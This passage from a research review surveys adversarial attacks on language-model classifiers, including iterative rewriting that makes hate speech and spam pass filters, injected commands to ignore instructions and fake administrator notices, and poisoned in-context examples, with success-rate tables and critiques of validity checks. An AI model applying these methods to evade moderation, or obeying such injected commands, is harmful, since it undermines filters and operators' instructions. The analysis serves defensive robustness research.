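PromptAttack is untargeted, since step 2 accepts any label but the correct one. SST-2, QQP and RTE have only two labels, so a successful attack always produces the opposite one, but the published rates combine the two directions. The table gives the success rates after filtering, with the standard deviation across the instructions given to the classifier. When the input was a pair, the attack edited only the first sentence or question. The team did not test CoLA.

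| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.8% ± 5.8 | 70.4% ± 7.2 | 56.0% ± 1.7 |
| QQP | 23.8% ± 19.1 | 48.7% ± 24.7 | 37.0% ± 8.1 |
| RTE | 34.8% ± 20.7 | 39.6% ± 18.9 | 34.3% ± 5.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 63.1% ± 21.3 | 69.9% ± 15.1 | 44.0% ± 6.2 |

The filter greatly affects the rates. Without it, they were 99.4% on SST-2, 47.4% on QQP and 52.3% on RTE for Llama 2 7B, and 89.2%, 50.1% and 43.9% for GPT-3.5.

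The number of attempts also affects the success rate. The best single edit against GPT-3.5 succeeded on 22.4% of SST-2 texts, 12.5% of QQP pairs and 11.1% of RTE pairs, so trying all nine edits multiplied the rate by two and a half to three. Synonyms alone flipped only 1.4% of SST-2 labels. Some of the gain may be luck, because the team ran GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's default settings, which sample its answers at random. If a model gave a wrong answer 5% of the time whatever the edit, nine attempts would produce at least one "success" for 37% of texts, and the success-rate formula does not subtract such flips.

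The team then added five sample edits to each editing instruction. This raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 on SST-2 from 56.0% to 75.2%, but lowered it against Llama 2 7B from 66.8% to 48.4%. Llama 2 7B often copied the arrow that separated the two halves of each sample, so the filter rejected its text. The texts GPT-3.5 wrote with these samples transferred well to the two Llama 2 models, with success rates of 87% to 90% on SST-2. On every task, these tailored texts fooled GPT-3.5 more often than the ready-made ones in AdvGLUE.

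### Cleaning the text first

A language model may be able to remove misleading edits that another model has added. In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) use a second language model to clean the text before it reaches the classifier. They describe the task to this model, warn it that the text may contain an attack, and ask it to preserve the meaning with as few changes as possible. They also tell it to correct spelling, remove redundant symbols and leave ordinary text alone. The classifier receives only the cleaned version.

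The table shows PromptAttack's success rates against GPT-3.5 before and after cleaning.

| Task | Before | After | Before, with sample edits | After, with sample edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 23.8% | 75.2% | 48.9% |
| QQP | 37.0% | 16.1% | 39.6% | 16.5% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 8.9% | 36.1% | 9.6% |
| MNLI, matched | 44.0% | 17.7% | 46.0% | 19.1% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 43.5% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 7.7% |

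Cleaning seems to help on every task, and most on mismatched MNLI, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The "before" figures are identical to those in the PromptAttack paper, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on the June version, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of model.

Their SST-2 accuracy figures, 43.0% without cleaning and 82.5% with it, are not comparable. The first is the accuracy that the best of the nine edits would leave, given an accuracy of 97.7% before the attack and a success rate of 56.0%. The second is the average over the nine edits taken one at a time, which is a much weaker attack.

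The cleaning model sometimes missed even obvious additions. It left ":(" at the end of "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", and the classifier labelled the review negative. Telling the cleaning model to look for such additions raised accuracy against stray characters from 89.1% to 97.7%. An attacker can also alter the cleaned text again. In five rounds of alternating attack and cleaning, accuracy rose to between 84% and 96% after each cleaning and fell to between 28% and 56% after each new attack. Some of those attacks changed the meaning, for instance by turning "appreciate" into "depreciate", so not every answer counted as an error was wrong.

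### Rewriting with feedback

PromptAttack uses the same nine instructions for every text and does not use a failed attempt to improve the next one. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks that use feedback from failed attempts. In Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), one model explains why the classifier gave its label, and a second turns that explanation into editing instructions. A third model rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar it is to the original. If the label stays the same or the similarity is too low, the attack revises the explanation and instructions, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor (StaDec) omits the first two steps. Its rewriting model gets the same instruction each time, and its only feedback is whether the last version flipped the label and passed the similarity check.

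Both attacks start from harmful texts and try to make a filter label them "harmless". They are therefore targeted in practice, and the rates below measure errors in that direction only. The team ran PromptAttack with its sample edits and without its meaning filter.

| Task | DyDec, GPT-4o | StaDec, GPT-4o | PromptAttack, GPT-4o | DyDec, Llama 3 70B | PromptAttack, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
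| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0.0% | 61.3% | 0.0% |

Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer models are no longer vulnerable to PromptAttack's small edits. This is plausible, but the tasks changed along with the models. A typo or a stray handle may change how a model classifies a lukewarm film review, but a hateful message usually stays plainly hateful after such an edit. Testing GPT-4o on SST-2 would show whether the newer models or the different tasks explain the result.

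The new attacks also depend on a model to check whether the rewritten text keeps the original meaning. When Llama 3 70B was the checker, StaDec often returned only short fragments of the original spam, and these still got high scores. This probably inflated StaDec's success rate against Llama 3 70B on the second spam dataset, which was 75.4% compared with DyDec's 61.3%. With GPT-4o, DyDec cost about 7 cents per text and StaDec 1.5 cents.

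### Small edits, arguments and commands against Jev

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that classic edits have become much less effective against at least one recent model. The researchers attacked Jev, the decision model that was also vulnerable to universal suffixes, using 862 questions on topics such as customer support and content moderation. A generator model proposed edits, then used a record of how close each had come to changing the answer, measured by Jev's probabilities, to propose new ones. For character and word edits, the researchers used separate greedy searches.

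After the search, a panel of models removed every variant whose correct answer had changed. The team sent each original and each altered text to Jev three times. An attack counted as successful only if Jev was right on at least two of the original runs and wrong on at least two of the altered ones. Unaltered questions got a wrong answer in 0.17% of repeated calls, so chance explains almost none of the successes.

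| Change to the text | Aim | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | any wrong answer | 8.0% |
| Synonyms | any wrong answer | 9.1% |
| Character edits | any wrong answer | 24.1% |
| A third party's opinion | a chosen answer | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background | a chosen answer | 67.4% |
| A flawed argument | a chosen answer | 77.2% |
| A notice posing as an administrator's | a chosen answer | 86.1% |
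| A command to ignore the instructions | a chosen answer | 92.0% |

The percentages count every change of answer, even when the attacker had chosen a particular one. Flawed arguments produced the chosen answer 71.0% of the time, and commands to ignore the instructions produced it 92.2% of the time.

Small edits achieved even their modest success rates only after a long search. Successful character edits took a median of 578 queries and successful word edits 109, compared with 24 for arguments and commands. Without a search, a single proposed rewording, character edit or synonym change flipped just 0.8% of answers in a smaller sample, a rate close to PromptAttack's results on GPT-4o.

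In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose the topic of the question. It answered "limit" with a confidence of 1.00, and no character edit, synonym or paraphrase changed that. When the attack added an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev answered "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. The argument contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them would probably miss it.

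Small edits may work better than these results suggest, because of how the questions were chosen. Jev supplied 586 of the 862 reference answers, which the team accepted when ten repeated runs agreed. Jev probably favors such consistent answers by a wide margin, which makes them harder to flip. But the same variants had similarly weak effects on eight open decision models, where synonyms flipped 3% to 10% of correct answers and paraphrases flipped 5% to 14%. None of the questions came from SST-2, CoLA, RTE or QQP, so these rates do not carry over directly to those tasks.

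Commands succeeded in *JevAdvBench*, although standard commands had changed none of Jev's correct answers in the earlier *FlipJev* tests. *FlipJev* used fixed wordings, while the search in *JevAdvBench* could revise each command for up to 96 queries. Without the search, commands succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The questions also differed, which may explain the rest of the gap.

Commands also affect general-purpose models very unevenly. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) reports that, in sentiment tests using prompts without solved examples, an injected suffix cut GPT-5's accuracy from 93.0% to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 90.5% to 85.0%. Sultana's team found that injected commands flipped at most 5.8% of GPT-4o's labels but 38% to 100% of Llama 3 70B's. They attribute GPT-4o's resistance to OpenAI's training it to put the developer's instructions above anything in the text. GPT-5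 is the newer model, so its result suggests that this resistance does not necessarily increase from one release to the next.

GPT-5 resisted attacks somewhat better when "positive" and "negative" were replaced with other label words, so that an injected label no longer matched the ones in use. When the prompt included solved examples, the best pair of substitutes raised its accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 61.1%.

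### One altered instruction for every text

A classifier normally uses the same instruction for every text, so one bad edit to the instruction can cause errors across a whole dataset. The best-known test of this is the PromptBench benchmark, from a paper now titled *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A separate paper, *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), reused the benchmark's name for a wider testing library.

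The team wrote some instructions that described the task and others that gave the model a role, such as an expert. They used each kind with and without three solved examples, and attacked the three best instructions in each of these four groups with seven methods. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replaced words, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger misspelled them. A fifth method added a random string, and a sixth added a phrase such as "and true is true". For the seventh, the team wrote instructions in six languages and translated them into English to imitate the phrasing of non-native speakers.

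The attacks search for edits to the instruction that maximize the model's total loss on the correct labels across the dataset. They are therefore untargeted, and each produces one instruction for all the texts. The texts don't change, so their correct labels stay the same as long as the edits don't change the question the model has to answer.

The result is a performance drop rate:

Performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original instruction)

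If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the drop rate is 1 − 72/90 = 0.20. It is negative if the altered instruction raises accuracy. The drop rate can understate the attack success rate, because corrected mistakes offset new ones. Suppose the model first labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, and the altered instruction makes 20 of those labels wrong but corrects two others. Accuracy again falls to 72%, for a drop rate of 0.20, but the untargeted success rate is 20/90, or 0.22.

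The table gives the average drop rates on the four benchmarks, with their standard deviations across attacks and instructions.

| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B chat | Vicuna 13B | Flan-UL2 | Flan-T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.24 ± 0.38 | 0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.83 ± 0.26 | 0.03 ± 0.12 | 0.04 ± 0.11 |
| CoLA | 0.13 ± 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.31 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.81 ± 0.22 | 0.13 ± 0.20 | 0.16 ± 0.19 |
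| QQP | 0.16 ± 0.38 | 0.16 ± 0.30 | 0.59 ± 0.33 | 0.51 ± 0.41 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| RTE | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.39 | 0.78 ± 0.23 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.13 |

The model matters more here than the task. CoLA has the highest rate for both Flan models and for ChatGPT, but RTE has the highest for Llama 2 and the lowest for ChatGPT. The standard deviation is larger than the average in most cells. ChatGPT's average of 0.17 on SST-2, for example, probably reflects many altered instructions that had little effect and a few that did great damage.

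Vicuna's average drop rate of 0.83 is too high for ordinary misclassification. A perfect SST-2 classifier that switched to giving every text the same label would have a drop rate of only about 0.5. Vicuna must have either reversed many labels or often given answers that matched no label. The second seems more likely, and the paper marks some responses in its examples as unavailable.

GPT-4's results are not comparable with the rest either. Attacking it directly was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues gave it instructions altered to fool ChatGPT. Instructions transferred this way had only small effects on other models in the same study, which may partly explain GPT-4's low scores on CoLA and RTE. PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* lists the same six models with the same scores on these four tasks, and nothing newer.

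Solved examples in the prompt made the altered instructions less harmful. For task descriptions, the average drop fell from 0.43 to 0.16 on QQP, from 0.43 to 0.24 on CoLA and from 0.31 to 0.22 on SST-2. On RTE it hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.31. The examples probably help because they show the model the task and the expected form of answer even when the instruction is garbled.

### Altered examples and an untouched text

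An attacker can also edit the labelled examples in the prompt. If a model reads eight labelled reviews before the one it has to classify, it uses their wording as well as their labels, so editing an example can change the label the model gives the final review, even when that review is unchanged.

The most obvious attack, giving the examples wrong labels such as "negative" for "Amazing film!", works less well than one might expect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested reversed labels on sentiment, entailment and paraphrase, and concluded that small models "cannot flip their labels". In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did learn reversed labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

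Edits chosen by search work better, even when the labels in the examples stay correct. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, advICL, named after in-context learning, the usual term for learning from examples in the prompt. It ranks the words in the examples by importance, as TextFooler does for words in the text being classified. It then inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or replaces whole words, and keeps the edit that most reduces the probability of the correct label for the text being classified, which it leaves unchanged. Each example must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its original. The attack is untargeted and needs only the model's output scores.

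| Model and task | Clean accuracy with 1, 4 and 8 examples | Success rate with 1, 4 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, SST-2 | 69.0%, 81.8%, 92.2% | 41.9%, 44.0%, 56.4% |
| Vicuna 7B, SST-2 | 79.8%, 79.2%, 82.8% | 28.1%, 45.3%, 67.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, RTE | 73.4%, 59.0%, 61.8% | 77.6%, 99.7%, 100% |
| Vicuna 7B, RTE | 73.0%, 69.8%, 68.2% | 57.9%, 91.9%, 99.1% |

The success rate rises with the number of examples, even when clean accuracy rises too. Since the similarity limit applies to each example separately, eight examples allow far more edits in total than one. The near-perfect success rates on RTE are weaker evidence than they appear, because LLaMA with four or eight examples was only six to nine points more accurate than always choosing the more common label. The eight-example result for LLaMA on SST-2 is stronger evidence, since it classified 92.2% of the texts correctly before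 the attack.

These edits are specific to one text. To find edits that also work on other texts, the team tuned one set of examples on 15 texts in turn, for three rounds, and kept only changes that lowered accuracy on the whole group. On new SST-2 texts, LLaMA's accuracy with eight examples fell from 93.7% to 55.3%, compared with 71.4% for edits made for a single text. On RTE, it fell only from 63.9% to 57.7%. The examples may have pushed most SST-2 answers towards one label, but accuracy alone cannot show this.

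*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a targeted attack that adds a short suffix, such as "NULL" or "Remove", to each example in the prompt. It uses gradients to find suffixes that make the model answer "positive" whatever the text. The search follows HotFlip, but tests only a random sample of the shortlisted tokens at each step. The attack needs white-box access, so Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker publishes a model together with a ready-made prompt.

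The table shows accuracy on SST-2 separately for positive and negative texts.

| Model | Examples | Positive texts, clean | Positive texts, attacked | Negative texts, clean | Negative texts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 91.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 97.4% | 100% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 8 | 94.6% | 100% | 82.6% | 0.8% |
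| LLaMA 13B | 8 | 95.8% | 100% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

With eight examples, the suffixes made Llama 3.1 label every review positive, so the directional success rate from negative to positive was 100%. It was at least 91% with four examples and at least 15% with two. The table reports only attacks that target "positive", so it does not show whether "negative" would be equally easy to force.

The team also repeated a version of the advICL attack. With eight examples, it reduced LLaMA 13B's accuracy on negative texts only from 90.0% to 87.6%. Suffixes that the team found with one set of examples still worked with others, and those found on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, worked on SST-2.

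Adding clean examples to the prompt restored some of the lost accuracy. Placing them before four altered examples raised accuracy on negative texts from 19.0% to 69.6% for Vicuna and from 8.2% to 41.8% for Llama 3.1. Placing them after the altered examples raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to a similar 43.8% but did not improve Vicuna's.

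## Whether the correct label survives the edit

A changed answer is an error only if the original label is still correct. For each task, the table gives one invented edit that changes the correct label.

| Task | Original | After the edit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "The lead performance is incredible." | "The lead performance is implausible." | positive, then negative |
| CoLA | "The boys sing well." | "The boys sings well." | acceptable, then unacceptable |
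| RTE | "The firm hired 40 engineers in May." / "The firm hired at least 30 engineers." | second sentence: "The firm hired at least 50 engineers." | entailment, then not entailment |
| QQP | "How tall is Serena Williams?" / "What is Serena Williams's height?" | first question: "How tall is Venus Williams?" | duplicate, then not duplicate |

Ordinary attacks could produce all four. "Implausible" is a synonym for the literal sense of "incredible", an attack that inserts letters can turn "sing" into "sings", and methods that look for similar words often propose replacing one number or name with another.

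Researchers check either whether a careful reader would still give the edited text its original label or whether the text still means the same. The second test is usually stricter. For example, changing the score in a match report changes its meaning, but the report is still sports news. The share of edits counted as invalid in a study therefore depends on which test was used.

### Why CoLA is the hardest case

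On SST-2, RTE and QQP, an edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the label. On CoLA it may not, because the labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical. "She gave the museum a painting" is acceptable, but most speakers would reject "She donated the museum a painting", which means almost the same thing.

Many attacks also damage grammar as a side effect. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, on texts that TextFooler had altered, and it flagged more errors in half of them than in their originals. One edit turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". A reader can probably still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but a similar edit to an acceptable sentence in CoLA would usually make it unacceptable.

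Misspellings are harder to judge. Someone who ignores the typo in "The dog chsaed the cat" would call the sentence acceptable, but a stricter reader would not. CoLA's labels come from linguists' verdicts on sentence structure, so they don't establish whether a misspelling makes a sentence unacceptable.

Valid attacks are therefore harder to make from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" than the other way around. The edit must make the model misclassify the sentence while leaving its grammar intact, and a careless edit often breaks the grammar. A careless edit rarely repairs a bad sentence, so the "unacceptable" label usually remains correct. There are exceptions, because many of CoLA's bad sentences are one word away from a good one. For example, replacing "donated" with "gave" in the museum sentence would make "acceptable" the correct label.

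In a hypothetical example, if an attack flips the classifier's prediction on 200 acceptable sentences and 50 unacceptable ones, and the edit changes the correct label in 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, then only 60 and 45 of the flips are real errors. The valid share is 30% for acceptable sentences, 90% for unacceptable ones, and 42% overall. CoLA has more than twice as many acceptable sentences as unacceptable ones, so a combined success rate will usually depend mostly on the acceptable sentences, where flips are less trustworthy.

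A model trained to judge acceptability is a poor check on whether an edited sentence is still grammatical. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried such a BERT model as an automatic measure of fluency, and it rated strings of jumbled words as very acceptable. They switched to the probability that XLNet, a general language model, gives to a sentence, adjusted for length. This agreed well with human ratings of fluency, but a rare sentence can have a low probability and still be grammatical. The BERT model's mistakes also show that valid attacks on CoLA are possible, since the correct label for jumbled words is "unacceptable" regardless of the model's output.

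### What the automatic checks miss

An attack may try hundreds of candidate texts, too many for a person to review, so attack software filters them automatically.

The most common filter is a minimum score from a sentence-similarity model. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared BERT-Attack with BAE, which also takes its replacement words from BERT. BAE required a similarity of at least 0.936, and BERT-Attack only 0.2. People agreed that the meaning survived for only 3 of 100 BAE replacements and 7 of 100 BERT-Attack replacements. Replacements with higher scores were more often valid, but a high score does not guarantee that a particular edit is valid. Changing one name or number in a long sentence may barely lower the score.

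Synonym lists are also unreliable. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of another sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". The word vectors that TextFooler uses did worse. Of the 30 nearest words to each replaced word, an average of only about 1.2 were WordNet synonyms, and 0.2 had the right sense. This test is strict, since WordNet omits many words that would work as replacements.

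Grammar checkers miss errors and can't detect a reversal of meaning. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool overlooked most wrong verb forms, which are the errors that matter on CoLA. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an SST-2 example in which BERT-Attack reversed the sentiment by changing "I love the way" to "I hate the way". A checker would find no error in that edit, but it might flag "takke these great leaps of faith", which any reader can understand.

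Limits on the number of changed words have a similar weakness. A 15% limit allows one change in a seven-word review, which is enough to replace "love" with "hate".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* presents TFAdjusted, a stricter variant of TextFooler. Its similarity thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, were set at the level where raters, on average, agreed that the meaning survived. It also adds a grammar checker, LanguageTool. With these changes, the success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on the MR film reviews and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI. Removing one check at a time raised the MR rate to 52.9% without the word threshold and 28.7% without the sentence threshold, but only to 11.6% without the grammar checker.

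Hauser and colleagues point out that thresholds this strict also reject many edits that people consider valid, so the fall does not mean that 76% of the MR texts had been invalid. Some convincing attacks still pass the thresholds. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's answer.

### How people judged the edited texts

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would assign. Later researchers asked raters more pointed questions and found many more problems.

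In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks. They showed people each edited review without the original and asked for its sentiment. Each row of the table covers 50 texts, and the edited texts are split equally between the two attack directions. TYC is an older attack that uses gradients.

| Texts (model's accuracy under attack) | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell | Reads naturally |
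|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86% | 6% | 7% | 72% |
| TextFooler (74%) | 69% | 21% | 10% | 74% |
| HotFlip (75%) | 57% | 27% | 15% | 48% |
| HotFlip (93%) | 44% | 40% | 16% | 62% |
| TYC (75%) | 33% | 33% | 34% | 28% |

People disagreed with the official label of unedited reviews, or could not decide, 13% of the time. TextFooler raised that share to 31%, and the other attacks raised it much further. HotFlip's weaker version, which could change only one word, reversed the sentiment more often than its stronger version. In a short, clear review, the easiest way to flip the classifier's label with one word is probably to replace the word that carries the opinion. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" in this way. Many of the resulting texts still read naturally, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the original label is still correct.

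Hauser's team used the stricter test of meaning, highlighting each replaced word in context and asking people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that the change preserved the meaning. They reasoned that people who see two long texts with a few differences tend to call them similar without checking the details. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree".

Most attacks change several words, and the team counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

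share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

With q = 0.24, the chance that every replacement is valid is 24% for one replacement, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Using the actual numbers of changed words, the team estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. The formula assumes that replacements are independent. The tests included news articles and Yelp reviews, where a wrong word often leaves the label intact, so the estimate doesn't mean that the other 96% of TextFooler's successes had the wrong label.

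The 2023 framework by Chen and colleagues combined the two tests, counting an edited text as valid only if it kept both its label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. By this standard, 25.5% of texts from an attack that predicts words from context were valid, compared with 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typo attack. The team then measured how validity changes with the size of the edit. For each figure in the table, three people judged 50 successful texts and decided by majority vote.

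| Type of edit | Valid at 5% change | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, as a share of characters | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
| Synonyms, as a share of words | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Words predicted from context | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Changed word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Irrelevant text added at the end | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% |

For the added text, the percentages measure the loss of sentence similarity, not the share of changed words. Small typos were nearly always harmless, while more than half of the synonym edits failed even at the lowest level. Changed word endings, such as "comedies" for "comedy", were the safest edits by this test. On CoLA they would be among the most dangerous, because a wrong ending often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

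Chen and colleagues propose scoring a model at several levels of change and giving the smallest edits the most weight. With their settings, the lowest level counts for half of the score and the next for a quarter. This worked better than filtering by grammar, similarity or fluency, but it doesn't remove the many small synonym edits that change the correct label.

### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

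Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, describe how they built AdvGLUE, the ready-made collection of attacked inputs. They drew on 14 attack methods, including hand-written tests, and left out CoLA because they knew of no well-defined automatic attack for it. Texts from the word-replacement and misspelling attacks had to pass these filters:

1. The team attacked one of three models, a BERT, a RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models, and kept a text only if it also fooled the other two.
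2. They discarded texts with more than 15% of the words changed.
3. Five trained workers labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

To qualify, the workers first had to answer at least 85% of 20 unaltered practice examples correctly. The table shows where the successful attacks were excluded, averaged over five word-editing methods.

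| Task | Did not fool all models | Too many words changed | Too little agreement | People chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Wang and colleagues discarded about 90% to 95% of the attacked texts, most of them before anyone had read them. Often this was because a text fooled only one or two of the models, which has nothing to do with whether its label was still correct. Their breakdown therefore does not support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of the attacked texts changed the meaning or misled people.

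People saw between 15% and 23% of the texts and rejected more than half of those. For each method, the next table gives the share of successful attacks that the whole process discarded and the share that people rejected among the texts they saw. SememePSO takes replacements from a dictionary of word meanings, TextBugger misspells words, and CompAttack combines several kinds of edit.

| Attack | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | MNLI |
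|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 90%, 22% | 88%, 26% | 90%, 45% | 87%, 35% |
| TextFooler | 91%, 63% | 89%, 57% | 97%, 71% | 98%, 78% |
| BERT-Attack | 90%, 52% | 92%, 68% | 98%, 83% | 96%, 80% |
| SememePSO | 91%, 65% | 92%, 67% | 97%, 71% | 96%, 77% |
| CompAttack | 87%, 50% | 91%, 59% | 94%, 74% | 95%, 83% |

On SST-2, misspellings and TextFooler had almost equal total discard rates, but people rejected 22% of the misspelled texts as invalid, compared with 63% of TextFooler's. Misspellings had the lowest human rejection rate on every task. Filtering removed 89% to 97% of the texts from T3 and SCPN, which rewrite whole sentences, on these four tasks, but the paper does not report how many each filter removed.

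Rejection rates were higher on QQP and MNLI than on SST-2 for all five methods. Changing a word in one half of a pair can easily break the relation between the halves. But part of the difference may arise because people find some of these tasks harder even without an attack. On unaltered examples, individual workers were right 89.2% of the time on SST-2, 86.4% on QQP and 80.4% on MNLI. If five workers made their mistakes independently, about 9%, 14% and 25% of unaltered examples would get fewer than the required four correct votes.

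The filters may also have affected the validity of the texts that people saw. The limit on changed words probably removed many invalid edits. The requirement to fool all three models may have raised their share, since an edit that turns a positive review into a negative one should change every model's answer.

Some invalid examples still reached the finished AdvGLUE collection. In one QQP pair, one question asks about learning mixed martial arts (MMA) at 24. The attack changed the other from "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now ask nearly the same thing, but the official label is still "not equivalent", so AdvGLUE counts the answer "equivalent" as an error. A few of the errors behind low AdvGLUE scores may therefore be correct answers.

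### Correcting a reported success rate

If people have checked a random sample of an attack's successes, the correction is simple:

Valid success rate = reported success rate × (1 − share of successes with a changed or unclear label)

TextFooler had a success rate of 95.4% on SST-2 in the AdvGLUE experiments, and people rejected 63% of the texts they saw. The valid success rate is therefore 95.4% × 0.37, or about 35%. Using the total discard rate of 90.6% would give only 9%, because that rate also counts texts that failed to fool a second model. The 35% is a rough estimate, since people saw only texts that had passed the earlier filters.

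The correction can also underestimate what an attacker could do. If TextFooler stopped at an invalid edit, it might have found a valid one by continuing. A better experiment applies the validity test during the search, as TFAdjusted does, and then has people check the results. For a targeted attack, the correction needs a separate share of invalid edits for each direction of label change, especially on CoLA.

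### Attackers who need not preserve the meaning

A security attacker may have no reason to keep the text close to an original. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter can misspell half the words or rewrite the message completely, as long as the victim still understands the insult. Chen and colleagues therefore keep visible typos in their tests. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of people who share illegal copies of a document with readers who know that someone has altered the file and don't mind. By this argument, the strict tests of meaning and fluency exclude many attacks that would work in practice.

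The argument is convincing for meaning and fluency, but an attack still succeeds only if the classifier's label is wrong for the edited text. If the rewritten message is no longer abusive, the filter is right to let it through. Similarly, someone who can replace a negative review with any text can write a positive one, and a classifier that labels it positive has made no error.

Some attackers also need their text to look normal. A phishing email has to get past both the spam filter and the recipient, and a fake review is of little use if customers notice that a program has garbled it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine attacks with 378 participants, who identified 60.3% of the edited texts as computer-altered. The participants also suspected 21.4% of the unedited texts, according to a summary in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial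 Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025).

In a 2025 study, Tonni and colleagues found much less suspicion when they asked people to rate single film-review sentences on a five-point scale. People rated 27% of the edited sentences as probably or certainly altered, compared with 17% of the originals. The studies used different attacks and questions, so the gap between 60% and 27% is hard to interpret. All three raters gave the same score to only 43 of 315 sentences. TextFooler's sentences seemed less suspicious than misspelled ones, averaging 2.24 against 2.55, where 5 means certainly altered. In the AdvGLUE experiments, people rejected the labels of TextFooler's texts far more often than those of misspelled texts, so an edit that looks less suspicious may be more likely to change the correct label.

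## How the tasks compare under the same attack

Success rates depend on the attack, the victim model and the limits on edits, as well as on the task. BERT-Attack, for example, flipped 58% of correct SST-2 labels when the victim model was BERT and 98% when it was RoBERTa. Ranking tasks by how easily their labels flip therefore requires running the same attack on the same type of model.

### Six attacks on four tasks

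In *DA³*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) made the widest comparison of this kind that includes CoLA. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base separately on SST-2, MRPC, CoLA and RTE, then ran six untargeted attacks on the validation sets. Five were older attacks with TextAttack's default settings, and the sixth was their own. Each table cell gives the success rate against BERT, then RoBERTa.

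| Attack | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
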